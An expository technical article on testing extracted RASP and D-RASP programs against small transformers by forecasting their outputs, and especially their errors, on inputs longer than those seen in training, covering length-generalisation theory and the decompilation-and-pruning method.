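# Testing an interpretation of a transformer by forecasting its behaviour on longer inputs

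## What the test asks of an extracted program

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One branch tries to translate a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, into a short program that a person can read and run. Researchers may then claim that this program is the algorithm the network runs. That claim needs a hard test, because a program can match the network's answers on every input anyone has tried and still describe a different procedure.

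To test a program extracted from a transformer, researchers freeze the program, run it on inputs longer than any used to train the transformer or extract the program, and record its outputs before running the transformer on the same inputs. If the program is the transformer's algorithm, its outputs should match the transformer's, even where the transformer is wrong.

### What a transformer computes

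A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed alphabet. The tokens are words and word fragments in a language model, and letters, numbers or brackets in the small networks used in this line of research. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every symbol in the alphabet and predicts that the next token will be the symbol with the highest logit.

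Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For position i the layer computes a score s(i, j) for every position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights:

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)), with k running from 1 to i.

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of what the earlier positions hold. If the scores are equal, the result is a plain average. If one score is much higher than the rest, attention in effect copies from that position. A layer usually contains several of these operations, called heads, side by side. The second part of the layer is a small network that applies the same function to the vector at each position separately.

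### RASP and a three-line program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute. Bau Lab's *Thinking Like Transformers* explains how RASP's parts correspond to a transformer's. A program starts from tokens and their indices, applies element-wise operations in place of the per-position layers, and uses two operations, select and aggregate, in place of attention. Select determines which positions each position reads from, and aggregate averages the values at those positions. RASP has no loops or branches. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step once for every input token, at least within a single prediction.

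Several dialects exist. The one that matters most for extraction is D-RASP, which Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, designed as a target for translating trained transformers. Here is a D-RASP program that finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
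3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Line 1 has an empty selector, so it averages the tokens with equal weight on every position. The result, a1, is a histogram of each symbol's share of the input so far. Line 2 scales up each share and passes it to the logit of the same symbol. The full version has one more argument, which blanks out the markers at the start and end of the string. Line 3 turns the logits into probabilities, and because of the scaling, the symbol with the largest share gets nearly all the probability.

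Huang and colleagues work through the string "o b r o" in their conference slides. With a start marker in front and a separator behind, the last position averages over six tokens. The letter o has a share of 2/6, and b and r have 1/6 each, so the program outputs o. The program's three lines contain no reference to length, so they also give an answer for a string of four hundred letters.

### Length generalisation and the RASP conjecture

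Inputs are in-distribution if they are like those in a network's training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ systematically. Here, the out-of-distribution inputs differ mostly in being longer. A network shows length generalisation if it stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training data.

Transformers can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on for some tasks, but fail badly on others. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. On parity, where the network must decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, their networks did no better than chance once the test strings were five or more tokens longer than the training strings.

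To explain the difference they proposed the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. It concerns transformers trained until they are close to perfect on their training distribution. Such a network is likely to generalise in length on a task if three conditions hold:

1. Realizability: a single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can compute the correct next token at every input length.
2. Simplicity: that computation can take the form of a program in RASP-L, a restricted dialect chosen to contain what transformers learn easily.
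3. Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program gets them right and then goes wrong on other inputs.

Transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when one short RASP-L program works for all lengths. This claim depends heavily on RASP-L's restrictions. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it may not use operations such as halving a position number, because a transformer might need different position vectors for that at each input length. Variables must be small integers. Parity falls outside the dialect because the obvious parallel method adds up the whole string and then checks whether the total is odd, and on longer strings the totals exceed any in the training data.

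An experiment by Zhou and colleagues illustrates the third condition. Networks they trained on counting sequences of a single length did not generalise to other lengths at all. They think uniform training data allow a shortcut, a program that fits every training example but does not perform the task correctly at other lengths.

### From a program that exists to the program that runs

To apply the conjecture, one looks for a short program that solves a task and uses its existence to predict whether a trained network will work on longer inputs, without examining the network's weights. Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture "phenomenological" and decline to claim that the trained weights resemble those one would get by compiling the program into a transformer. They do find it plausible that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set, but they leave most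 of the investigation of this stronger idea to later work.

Bakalova (2026), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, writes that theory predicts certain programs, but nobody could be certain that trained transformers implement them. Researchers already had a compiler that turns a RASP program into a transformer, but they had no general way to recover a program from an ordinary trained transformer.

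Knowing the task isn't enough to fill the gap, because different programs can solve the same task. Huang and colleagues extracted different programs from networks that copy strings in which no pair of adjacent symbols occurs twice. One program builds combinations of three symbols in a per-position step, while another uses only selection and aggregation. A researcher who knew only the task would have had to guess which network used which program.

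The conjecture gives a reason to expect errors on long parity strings, but it does not predict which strings the transformer will get wrong or what it will answer. An extracted program gives an output for every input, so a researcher can use it to forecast both. This makes extraction attractive, and also makes an extracted program much easier to refute than the conjecture.

### The test, step by step

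N(x) is the network's output on input x, and P(x) is the program's. The test uses held-out inputs that are longer than any used to train the network or extract the program. Researchers freeze P, sample inputs at these lengths, and compute and store P(x) for each. They then run the network on the same inputs and compare its outputs with the stored ones. The match accuracy is the share of inputs on which P(x) = N(x).

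Freezing the program has to include its matrices as well as its lines of code. In D-RASP, the matrices inside select and project are part of the program and may contain arbitrary numbers, so a three-line program could have many adjustable values. If someone can retune those values after seeing how the network behaves on long inputs, a good match no longer counts as a forecast.

"Same output" also needs a definition when the answer has several tokens, as in copying or sorting. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so a single disagreement in a long sorted list makes the whole list a mismatch.

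None of this requires the correct answer. Whether the network is right, whether the program is right, and whether the two agree are separate questions that tend to get confused. For a string whose most frequent letter is o, there are five possible outcomes if we ignore which wrong letters are given.

| Network's output | Program's output | Is the network right? | Is the program right? | Do they agree? |
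|---|---|---|---|---|
| o | o | yes | yes | yes |
| b | o | no | yes | no |
| o | b | yes | no | no |
| b | b | no | no | yes |
| b | r | no | no | no |

Averaged over many inputs, the third column gives the network's task accuracy, the fourth the program's task accuracy, and the last the match accuracy.

A program can score well on the first row without describing how the network works. A programmer who knows the task could write a correct solution without ever looking at the network. If the network is right on 98% of the held-out inputs, this program has a match accuracy of 98%, even though it contains no information about the network. More generally, if the network is right on a share q of the inputs and the program on a share p, they must agree on at least p + q − 1 of them, however differently they work inside. Two systems that are each 98% accurate therefore agree on at least 96% of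 the inputs.

Agreement on an error, in the fourth row, is much less likely to happen by accident. The program has to fail on the same string as the network and give the same wrong letter, out of 25 possible wrong letters in a 26-letter alphabet. A program written from the task description alone would match the network's errors only by chance. A failure forecast is a prediction that an input belongs in this row.

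The program for the most frequent letter shows how much the distinction matters. For one network with a single layer, Huang and colleagues report a network accuracy of 98.4% on strings of 101 to 150 letters. The extracted program's task accuracy, over lengths up to 150, rounds to 100%, and its match accuracy to 99%. The remaining mismatches therefore look to be mostly in the second row, where the network errs and the program gives the right answer. Perhaps the network stumbles on near ties: in a string of 150 letters, a lead of one letter amounts to a difference in share of less than 0.7%. That is a guess, and nothing in the three lines would have led anyone to forecast such errors. The program is a good account of the network's successes and leaves its failures unexplained. (These figures do not come from held-out lengths in the strict sense either, since the extraction itself used inputs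 of up to 150 tokens.)

### Why agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence

Two simple but different rules can give the same answers on all short strings. For example, one rule might accept a string of opening and closing brackets if every bracket has a properly nested partner, while another also requires that the nesting never go more than four levels deep.

Five levels of nesting take at least ten brackets, so the two rules give the same result on every string of nine or fewer. At length ten, they differ on only one of the 42 properly nested strings, so even a test at that length could easily miss the difference. At length 20, they differ on 6,954 of the 16,796 properly nested strings, or 41%, and at length 30 on about three quarters.

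An auditor who had only short strings could extract either rule from a network and report perfect agreement. Some networks do have the depth limit. Huang and colleagues trained one on strings nested at most four deep, and the program they extracted permits another opening bracket only while the openings exceed the closings by fewer than four. The program uses each symbol's share of the input instead of its count, so it measures the excess against the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once in every string.

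How long an input must be to distinguish two rules depends on what the network outputs. This network lists the permitted next symbols at every position, so the two bracket rules already differ after four opening brackets, when one permits a fifth and the other does not. If the network output only a yes or no for the whole string, the two rules would give the same answer for every string up to length nine.

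The training data may be consistent with more than one rule, which is the concern behind the diversity condition in the RASP conjecture. A researcher extracting a program faces the same ambiguity and may choose a rule that the network doesn't follow. Longer inputs can expose this mistake even when nobody knows which rule the network learned.

Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 but did badly on much longer ones. They tried to extract programs that had to match the networks only up to length 50. This easier target made extraction possible for three of the six. The resulting programs did not match the networks on longer inputs, so they did not help explain why the networks failed there.

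### Forecasts and interventions

Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on the network. To test a claim that an attention head does a certain job, they switch the head off, or overwrite its output with a value from another input, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Success supports causal faithfulness, which means that the named parts do what the explanation says they do. The forecasting test leaves the network intact and changes the inputs. It can expose an explanation that is accurate only on familiar data, but a pass doesn't establish that the network's parts do what the corresponding lines of the program do. For example, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports attention patterns that predicted a network's behaviour without causally supporting it.

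Li and colleagues also give the clearest case for using prediction on unseen inputs as a standard. They argue that the field should measure progress in understanding by such predictions as well as by interventions, and they compare the goal to an engineered instrument's tolerances, which specify where it may fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says more tentatively that full understanding of a model may make its out-of-distribution behaviour predictable, although detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge for current methods.

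Neither study applies every requirement of the strict test. Li and colleagues make their forecasts using only in-distribution data, as the test requires, but they use attention patterns to infer which general rule a network follows and don't produce a program that runs. The unfamiliar inputs in their bracket experiment are also no longer than the familiar ones. Huang and colleagues do produce a program and compare it with the network input by input at lengths beyond the training range, but they also use data from those lengths to extract the program. The requirement to name a specific failure comes from work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, which inspected attention patterns and proposed a specific way in which the model would go wrong.

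## Choosing tasks, networks and input lengths

Before extracting any program, a researcher has to choose the tasks, train the networks, decide which networks to keep and fix the lengths of the test inputs. Poor choices can ruin the test. Any correct program will pass if every network is right on every test input, and no algorithm can forecast a failure caused by an accident of training.

### Position offsets

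Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, who designed D-RASP, took their set-up from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They train small networks similar to GPT-2 from scratch, each on a single task. Training inputs are at most 50 tokens long, and test inputs have 51 to 150.

A network of this type learns a separate vector for each position. If every training input began at position 1, training would never fit the vectors for positions 51 to 150 to the task, and they would stay more or less random. On a string of length 100, the network would add these random vectors to half of the tokens and would probably fail, even if it had learned a perfect procedure for the first 50 positions. A program could reproduce such errors only by including the random numbers themselves, which would not count as an algorithm.

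Starting each training input at a random position lets training reach every position vector. An input of length k gets the vectors numbered 1 + o to k + o, where o is a random offset and k + o is at most the size of the network's window. With a window of 150, a string of 50 letters can occupy any stretch from 1–50 to 101–150. Zhou and colleagues get the same effect by filling the window with several independent examples and shifting it at random, which they say also encourages the network to treat all positions alike.

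Offsets give positions 1 and 140 trained vectors, but the two positions never occur together in a training input of 50 tokens, so the data don't constrain how strongly attention links them. Huang, Yang and colleagues warn that accidental attention between distant positions could hamper length generalisation. Anyone who sees errors at length 140 should check for such attention before attributing them to the learned procedure.

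### Tasks with informative errors

The task should have one correct answer per input, so that any other answer is clearly an error. When the task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, Zhou and colleagues use only strings with no tie for most frequent.

It also helps to choose a task with many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so a program that is wrong at random half the time will match half of the network's errors. Zhou and colleagues' letter task has an alphabet of 52 symbols, which leaves 51 wrong answers for each string. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' bracket networks list the permitted next symbols, which also allows many wrong answers.

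The answer format can determine whether a network appears to generalise. In the master's thesis *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) trained networks to report the most frequent symbol in one of two formats. On inputs of length 91 to 100, networks that gave the symbol once were right 92% of the time, while those that had to repeat it once for every input token scored 0%. The second score rose to 90% when Cheng cut the output off at the correct length, so these networks had mostly found the right symbol but failed to stop. A failure like this is a good target for a forecast if the program must also predict the end-of-output marker.

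### Keeping networks that fail

The sample has to include networks that fail, because matching a network's errors is the hardest part of the test and a good network makes few errors.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks of several sizes for each task and kept the one that generalised best to longer inputs. For some algorithmic tasks they also kept other networks, which differed in architecture and in how well they generalised. At least one network generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks and on 14 of the 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule).

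This selection suits the paper's question of whether networks that generalise contain short programs, but it is poorly suited to testing forecasts of failure. Most of the failing networks it keeps come from tasks on which every network failed. It discards most of the networks that failed on a task where another network succeeded, and those are the most likely to follow a definite procedure that breaks at some length.

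Networks that generalise poorly to longer inputs are easy to find. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report that architecture, random seed and the point at which training stops all affect length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to find the most frequent letter in strings of up to ten letters, and the networks' median accuracy on strings of 60 letters was about 50%. A program that forecast which half of the strings such a network gets wrong, and which of 51 wrong letters it gives, would have passed a very hard test. Attempts to extract programs from networks that generalise poorly have mostly failed so far, but a study should still include them and report the attempts. A fair way to choose networks would be to fix the seeds in advance and keep every network, or to draw networks from several bands of accuracy.

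### Which tasks generalise in experiments

To get a mix of successes and failures, it helps to know beforehand which result each task is likely to produce. Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks with short RASP-L programs and three without.

Networks generalised on four tasks: counting, finding the most frequent letter, copying a string without repeated symbols, and sorting. They failed on parity, addition, and copying strings made of only two symbols. Counting networks trained on sequences of 60 or more were nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. Copying networks trained up to length 40 were perfect at 50, and sorting networks did well at 50 if their training inputs had reached 35. Some of these tests are less demanding than the set-up above, in which a network is trained up to length 50 and tested at 150, because the main comparison uses inputs only ten tokens longer than the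 training inputs.

Zhou and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing tasks. They gave parity networks a scratchpad, on which the network writes the running result after each 1 in the string. Each prediction then needs only one step of the calculation, which a short RASP-L program can do. Most runs generalised perfectly to length 50 once training inputs were longer than 35. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first, which also shortens the program. After training on numbers of more than 40 digits, most of these runs could add 50-digit numbers, including sums with the longest possible chain of carries. When they kept the labels but left the answer in its usual order, networks failed on long carry chains until they added more of these to the training data. They derived these changes from the conjecture, so the success of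 the changes supports it more than sorting tasks into easy and hard would.

Zhou and colleagues neither expect nor observe perfect performance at arbitrary lengths. They attribute some of the decline to noisy training and limited numerical precision. An exact program won't reproduce these errors, so a few mismatches at the longest lengths don't necessarily mean that it misdescribes the network's procedure.

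### The formal framework

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it's often impossible to prove that a task lies outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised learner. They also used C-RASP, a RASP variant with exact rules. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions at which some condition holds, compare weighted sums of these counts with a constant, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a string of brackets is properly nested if

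- #open − #close ≥ 0 at every position, and
- #open = #close at the end,

where # is the number of occurrences so far.

For each n, the learner in the theorem selects from the transformers that have a window of n tokens and reproduce the target function exactly on every input of length up to n/2. Each of these has a complexity score, which adds up its layers and heads, its bits of precision, the size of its weights and a penalty for attention between distant positions. The learner selects one whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

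The theorem says that if one "Limit Transformer" computes the target at all lengths, then the chosen transformers are correct up to length n for every n above some threshold N₀. A Limit Transformer is a mathematical device with an unlimited window and fixed precision. It may use position only through vectors that repeat with a fixed period and through adjustments to attention that depend only on the distance between two positions and vanish beyond a certain range. The converse also holds if the complexity scores stay bounded. The proof works because a bounded score leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and long enough inputs rule out every wrong one.

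The assumptions are strong. The learner fits all inputs up to n/2 without error and isn't trained by gradient descent. The score isn't part of ordinary training, though Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation has a similar effect. Their transformers multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, leave out layer normalisation (which they say the theory can accommodate) and must perform the same internal computation at every offset. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also stresses that the guarantee is about a sequence of transformers trained on ever longer inputs. A real experiment trains one network at one maximum length.

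Even so, the theory predicts experimental results well. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises work by Huang, Yang and colleagues, who found that, across a range of algorithmic and formal-language tasks, ordinary training led to length generalisation on those that C-RASP with simple positional operations can express. A transformer may be able to represent a task outside this class at each length, but longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, we would expect length generalisation to fail on these tasks.

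### Evidence against the conjecture

Cheng's thesis argues that the RASP conjecture is wrong. Cheng generated 1,382 short programs from RASP-L's basic operations and trained networks on 137 of the resulting tasks. Exact-match accuracy was near zero on longer inputs, even with random offsets.

I don't think this refutes the conjecture, because the programs describe a different computation from the one the networks had to learn.

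Each of Cheng's programs maps a whole input to a whole output, but the conjecture is about the program that predicts the next token. A program that returns its input is as short as possible, yet Zhou and colleagues had already classed copying a binary string as hard for a network. Cheng also used one set of training parameters for all tasks, and acknowledges that the generator could not write next-token programs. The thesis does show how easy it is to assume that a task with a short program also has a short next-token program.

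*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious counterexample, using strings with an even number of a's and at most k a's in total. C-RASP can express this for any k, because a program can list the permitted totals (0, 2, 4 and so on). The theory therefore predicts length generalisation, but networks fail to generalise even at k = 50.

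Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the amount of training data needed. The list of totals grows with k, and their upper bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with k. A program that only checks whether a string has more than k a's needs a single constant, whose length in binary grows with log k, and the bound is then polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on this second kind of task. An upper bound doesn't prove that parity needs so many strings, but the explanation fits the results. It suggests choosing tasks by the size of their C-RASP programs as well as by whether a program exists.

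Li and Cotterell (2025) suggested that transformers consistently fail on regular languages (those a machine with finitely many states can recognise) outside a class narrower than C-RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports successful generalisation on such languages when C-RASP can express them. It points out that Li and Cotterell tested only three such languages and trained networks to classify strings rather than predict next tokens.

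### How long is long enough?

The two bracket rules, one with a depth limit and one without, also show how long an input can need to be before two programs disagree. If the depth must stay below k, the C-RASP program needs one extra condition, #open − #close ≤ k − 1 at every position. A string of fewer than k symbols can't reach depth k, so the two programs agree on every such string. If they only accept or reject complete strings, they agree on every string up to length 2k − 1.

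With k = 200, a test at lengths 51 to 150 can't distinguish these programs. Extending the test to length 400 would distinguish them, but not if k were 1,000. Each extra binary digit in the constant doubles the length required, so a tiny change to a program can mean that the first disagreement occurs at a much greater length.

Long inputs can still be too shallow to reveal a limit on nesting depth. A string of 150 brackets can reach depth 75, but properly nested strings of that length, drawn uniformly at random, reach a depth of only about 14 on average. About one in 130 million reaches depth 40, so a random test at length 150 would almost certainly miss a depth limit of 40.

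In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask when a sufficient length can be calculated. For a class of programs up to a given size, they look for a length such that any two programs that ever disagree do so on some string no longer than that. Their clearest result is for finite automata, which read a string symbol by symbol and move between a fixed set of states. Strings up to length 2c − 2 suffice for automata with at most c states, so length 50 is enough for 26 states.

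This guarantee holds only if one checks every string up to the bound. There are about 2 × 10¹⁵ binary strings of length 50 or less, so a sample of a few thousand covers only a tiny fraction of them.

For one-layer C-RASP programs on binary strings, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that grows with T², where T limits the size of the program's constants. They also give a bound for some two-layer programs. These programs first run K tests, each checking whether a symbol's share of the input exceeds a threshold, and then count the positions where each test succeeds. The bound for these programs grows like T raised to a power proportional to K.

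In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) point out that the two-layer class has no constant offsets, such as the "k − 1" in the bracket program, and prove that it can't express nesting with a depth limit. They also prove that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even with two layers.

| Class of programs | Measure of size | Sufficient length | Source |
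|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer C-RASP | constants up to T | order of T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | constants up to T, K tests | order of T^O(K) | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP that counts only up to thresholds | program size S | exponential in S | Yang and colleagues |
| Unrestricted C-RASP, two or more layers | program size S | no computable bound | Yang and colleagues |

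### Why no bound exists in general

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn any of these equations into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

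The first step is to break the equation into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z, adding new unknowns for intermediate results. Each unknown gets its own letter, and the number of times that letter occurs represents the unknown's value. C-RASP can then check constants and sums directly by comparing counts.

Multiplication takes more work, because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. The solution is to make the string spell out the product. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is

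xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

with spaces added for readability. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capitals are auxiliary letters that let the program check the blocks. At every y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal. Each block therefore contains as many z's as there are x's. Further conditions on the order of the letters ensure that there is one block for every y.

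The last step is to join the strings for the small equations with a separator and require each unknown to have the same count wherever it appears. The program identifies which equation it is checking by counting the separators so far. All of this fits into two layers.

No algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a program's size. If one existed, it could be used to decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution. One would build the equation's program and compare it with a program that rejects everything, on all strings up to the computed length. The two programs would disagree on at least one of these strings exactly when the equation has a solution. But no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for every Diophantine equation.

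Yang and colleagues' conference slides illustrate the scale with x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴. The program must require every unknown to be at least 1, since zeros give trivial solutions. One solution is then x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. The letters for these four numbers alone total 1,150,360 symbols. The full construction also spells out the intermediate products, including w⁴, so the accepted string would have more than 10²² symbols. Unless a smaller solution exists, the program rejects every shorter string, just as a program that rejects everything would.

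### What a pass can establish

For any fixed program size there are only finitely many programs, so a sufficient length exists, but by the theorem no general method can calculate it. The result also applies to extracted programs, because a fragment of D-RASP can express the same functions as C-RASP. Passing the test at any finite length therefore never guarantees that a program will pass at all lengths, unless we know more about what the network can compute.

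Limited precision is one such piece of knowledge. Yang and colleagues prove an exponential bound on the required length for programs that can count only up to fixed thresholds, and show that these programs match transformers that round their attention weights to a fixed number of bits. The assumption is reasonable because real hardware also rounds. But the bound is of little practical use because it grows exponentially with a polynomial in the network's precision, width and depth. Yang and colleagues also prove that an exponential length is sometimes necessary, because a program that accepts only a string of exactly n a's can store n in about log₂ n bits.

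The networks in these experiments have position vectors for only about 150 tokens, so a claim about all lengths would have little meaning for them. Researchers need at most a claim about lengths up to 150. But there are about 10⁴⁵ binary strings of length 150, so they can test even this claim only on a sample.

A result by Zetzsche and colleagues offers some help in choosing that sample. If two one-layer or threshold-counting programs differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b repeated 1,000 times". The string may be exponentially long in the size of the programs, but its description is only polynomially long. This suggests adding highly repetitive strings to the random ones. For example, a tester who suspects a limit on bracket depth should include long runs of opening brackets, since 40 of them would expose a limit of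 40.

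## Extracting the program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extract a program from a trained network by decompilation. They first rewrite the whole network as a D-RASP program that computes the same outputs but can run to millions of lines. They then cut the program down to a few lines, after which its outputs no longer always match the network's. In their conference slides, they describe the method as the first, to their knowledge, to convert naturally trained transformers to RASP.

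### The operations of D-RASP

A D-RASP program has two kinds of variable. An activation variable v holds a vector v(i) for each position i. A selector s holds a number s(i, j) for each pair of positions, with j no later than i.

Every program starts with two activation variables. The vector token(i) has a 1 in the slot for the symbol at position i and zeros elsewhere, and pos(i) does the same for the position number. Four operations build the rest:

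- `select` compares a query variable q with a key variable k through a matrix A: s(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ A k(j). A version without a query uses a row vector b: s(i, j) = b k(j).
- `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, turns the sums into weights w(i, j) by the same exponential formula as an attention head, and takes an average: v(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) u(j), with j running from 1 to i.
- `element_wise_op` applies one function at every position: v(i) = f(v₁(i), …, vₘ(i)).
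- `project` turns a variable into a score for every symbol: p(i) = A v(i).

The program adds up all the scores from `project`, plus a constant bias if it has one, and converts the total into a prediction.

Since token and pos each contain a single 1, the matrices work as lookup tables. If the query and the key are both token, s(i, j) is the entry of A in the row for the symbol at i and the column for the symbol at j.

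### How one attention head becomes four selectors

The vector that enters the first layer at position i is

x(i) = E token(i) + P pos(i),

where E has a column for each symbol and P a column for each position. An attention head scores a pair of positions with two learned matrices, Q and K, as x(i)ᵀ Qᵀ K x(j). Both x(i) and x(j) are sums of two terms, so the product expands into four:

- s₁(i, j) = token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
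- s₂(i, j) = token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)
- s₃(i, j) = pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(j)
- s₄(i, j) = pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(j)

Each of these is a `select` operation. The table in s₁ shows how strongly each symbol attends to every other symbol, and the table in s₄ shows the same for positions. The four scores add up to the head's original score, so the attention weights don't change. The value the head moves is also a sum of two terms, so the program needs two `aggregate` lines, one for token and one for pos.

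This makes the matrices readable, because their rows and columns now stand for symbols and positions. Before the rewriting, one of the networks that find the most frequent letter represents each token by 256 numbers, which need not mean anything individually. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually produced a separate formula for each dimension. The D-RASP program doesn't grow with the network's width, and a network with 16 dimensions, trained on the two-symbol version of the task, yields a program of the same form.

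### The layer-norm assumption

The expansion above leaves out a step. Before a head reads a vector, a GPT-2-style network normalises it:

LN(x) = γ (x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β

Here x̄ and σ²(x) are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant. The division is a problem because σ²(x) depends on the whole vector. A change in the position part therefore changes the scale of the token part, so the four terms no longer separate.

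Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore assume that a linear step can replace each normalisation with negligible change to the network's behaviour:

LN(x) ≈ γ′ (x − x̄) + β, with γ′ constant.

They can then absorb this linear step into the neighbouring matrices. To support the assumption, they cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who found that trained language models can be fine-tuned to meet it with little loss of performance. Decompilation, however, has to work on a network as it is, without fine-tuning. The assumption tends to hold for networks that generalise to longer inputs and to fail for those that don't. Where it fails, the method yields no program.

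### An exact program of sixteen million lines

If the replacement is exact, one can use the transformer's weights to calculate a D-RASP program that computes the same outputs as the transformer on every input within its window. This is the paper's main theorem. The proof goes through the layers in order. After the first layer, the vector at each position is again a sum of matrices times known variables, so the same expansion works for the second layer, with more terms.

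Each variable stands for one route by which information can reach a layer, such as "the token, moved by head 3 of layer 1 and then by head 1 of layer 2". The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For the most frequent letter, the translation has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

These counts follow from how each layer multiplies the number of variables. Each of the four heads makes a moved copy of every variable, which multiplies the number by five. The per-position step, once split up as described below, adds a transformed copy of each and doubles the number again. Two variables therefore become 20, then 200, then 2,000 before the last layer. Each head in that layer needs a selector for every pair of variables, and 4 × 2,000² is 16 million.

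The exact program would pass the forecasting test at any length within the network's context window, because it is the network written in another notation, but it would not count as an explanation. The test becomes informative only once researchers simplify the program, because simplifying may remove something that matters on longer inputs.

### Pruning with trainable gates

Causal pruning reduces both the 56-line translation and the 16-million-line translation to the three-line program for the most frequent letter.

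The researchers prune from coarse to fine so that they never have to write out the full program. They start with the connections between whole components, such as the link from a head in layer 1 to a head in layer 2. Cutting one connection removes every D-RASP line that depends on it. They then unfold the surviving connections into separate routes and prune those, and finally prune individual selectors.

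Each connection e gets a gate with a trainable probability θₑ of staying open. If the gate is closed, the receiving component gets a constant vector instead of the real signal. The constant is also trainable, but it is the same for every input and position, so it carries no information about the string. Li and Janson (2024), who developed the technique, learned a different constant for each position, which would be less suitable for a program meant to work at all lengths.

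To find out which gates matter, the procedure also runs the network with gates partly open. It passes on a share α of the real signal and 1 − α of the constant, for random values of α, and measures how the output responds. Training then minimises

KL(network ‖ pruned network) + λ Σₑ θₑ.

The first term measures how much the pruned network's output probabilities differ from the original's, so correcting the original network's mistakes does not reduce the loss. The second is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ gives a shorter, less faithful program. The constants γ′ for the normalisation steps are trained at the same time.

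Huang, Bakalova and colleagues repeat this for many values of λ, on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and select the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%. A program can reach that threshold without reproducing any of the errors an accurate network makes.

The choice of λ often makes little difference. For 10 of the 21 networks that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues examined, every run above the threshold produced the same program, and for 17 the pruned graphs were contained in one another. For the rest, someone has to decide which version to freeze before the test. *Decompiling Transformers*, the companion website, lets readers switch between the shorter and longer versions.

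Different networks can also yield the same program. Pruning ten networks trained from different random seeds to find the most frequent letter left seven different graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program, since a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each operation.

### Splitting the per-position steps and substituting primitives

Pruning leaves the per-position steps as small neural networks, which are hard to read when they take several inputs. The researchers try to replace each one, f(v₁, …, vₘ), with a sum f₁(v₁) + … + fₘ(vₘ), and retrain the parts to preserve the network's output. Each part takes only one input, so it is easier to inspect, and pruning can remove it separately.

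This doesn't always work. It may not be possible to split a step that tests whether two things are both true, because no such sum can equal 1 when both inputs are 1 and equal 0 in the other three cases. In the published programs, 88% of the per-position steps have a single input.

In the last stage, the researchers try to replace learned matrices and functions with primitives from a library. Examples are "k==q", which matches equal symbols, "k==q-1", which matches a position with the one before it, and "harden", which puts a 1 at a vector's largest entry and zeros elsewhere. They keep a primitive only if the program still matches the network well enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, they train the matrix towards sparse whole-number entries. If none fits a per-position step, they feed the step sample inputs and examine the outputs.

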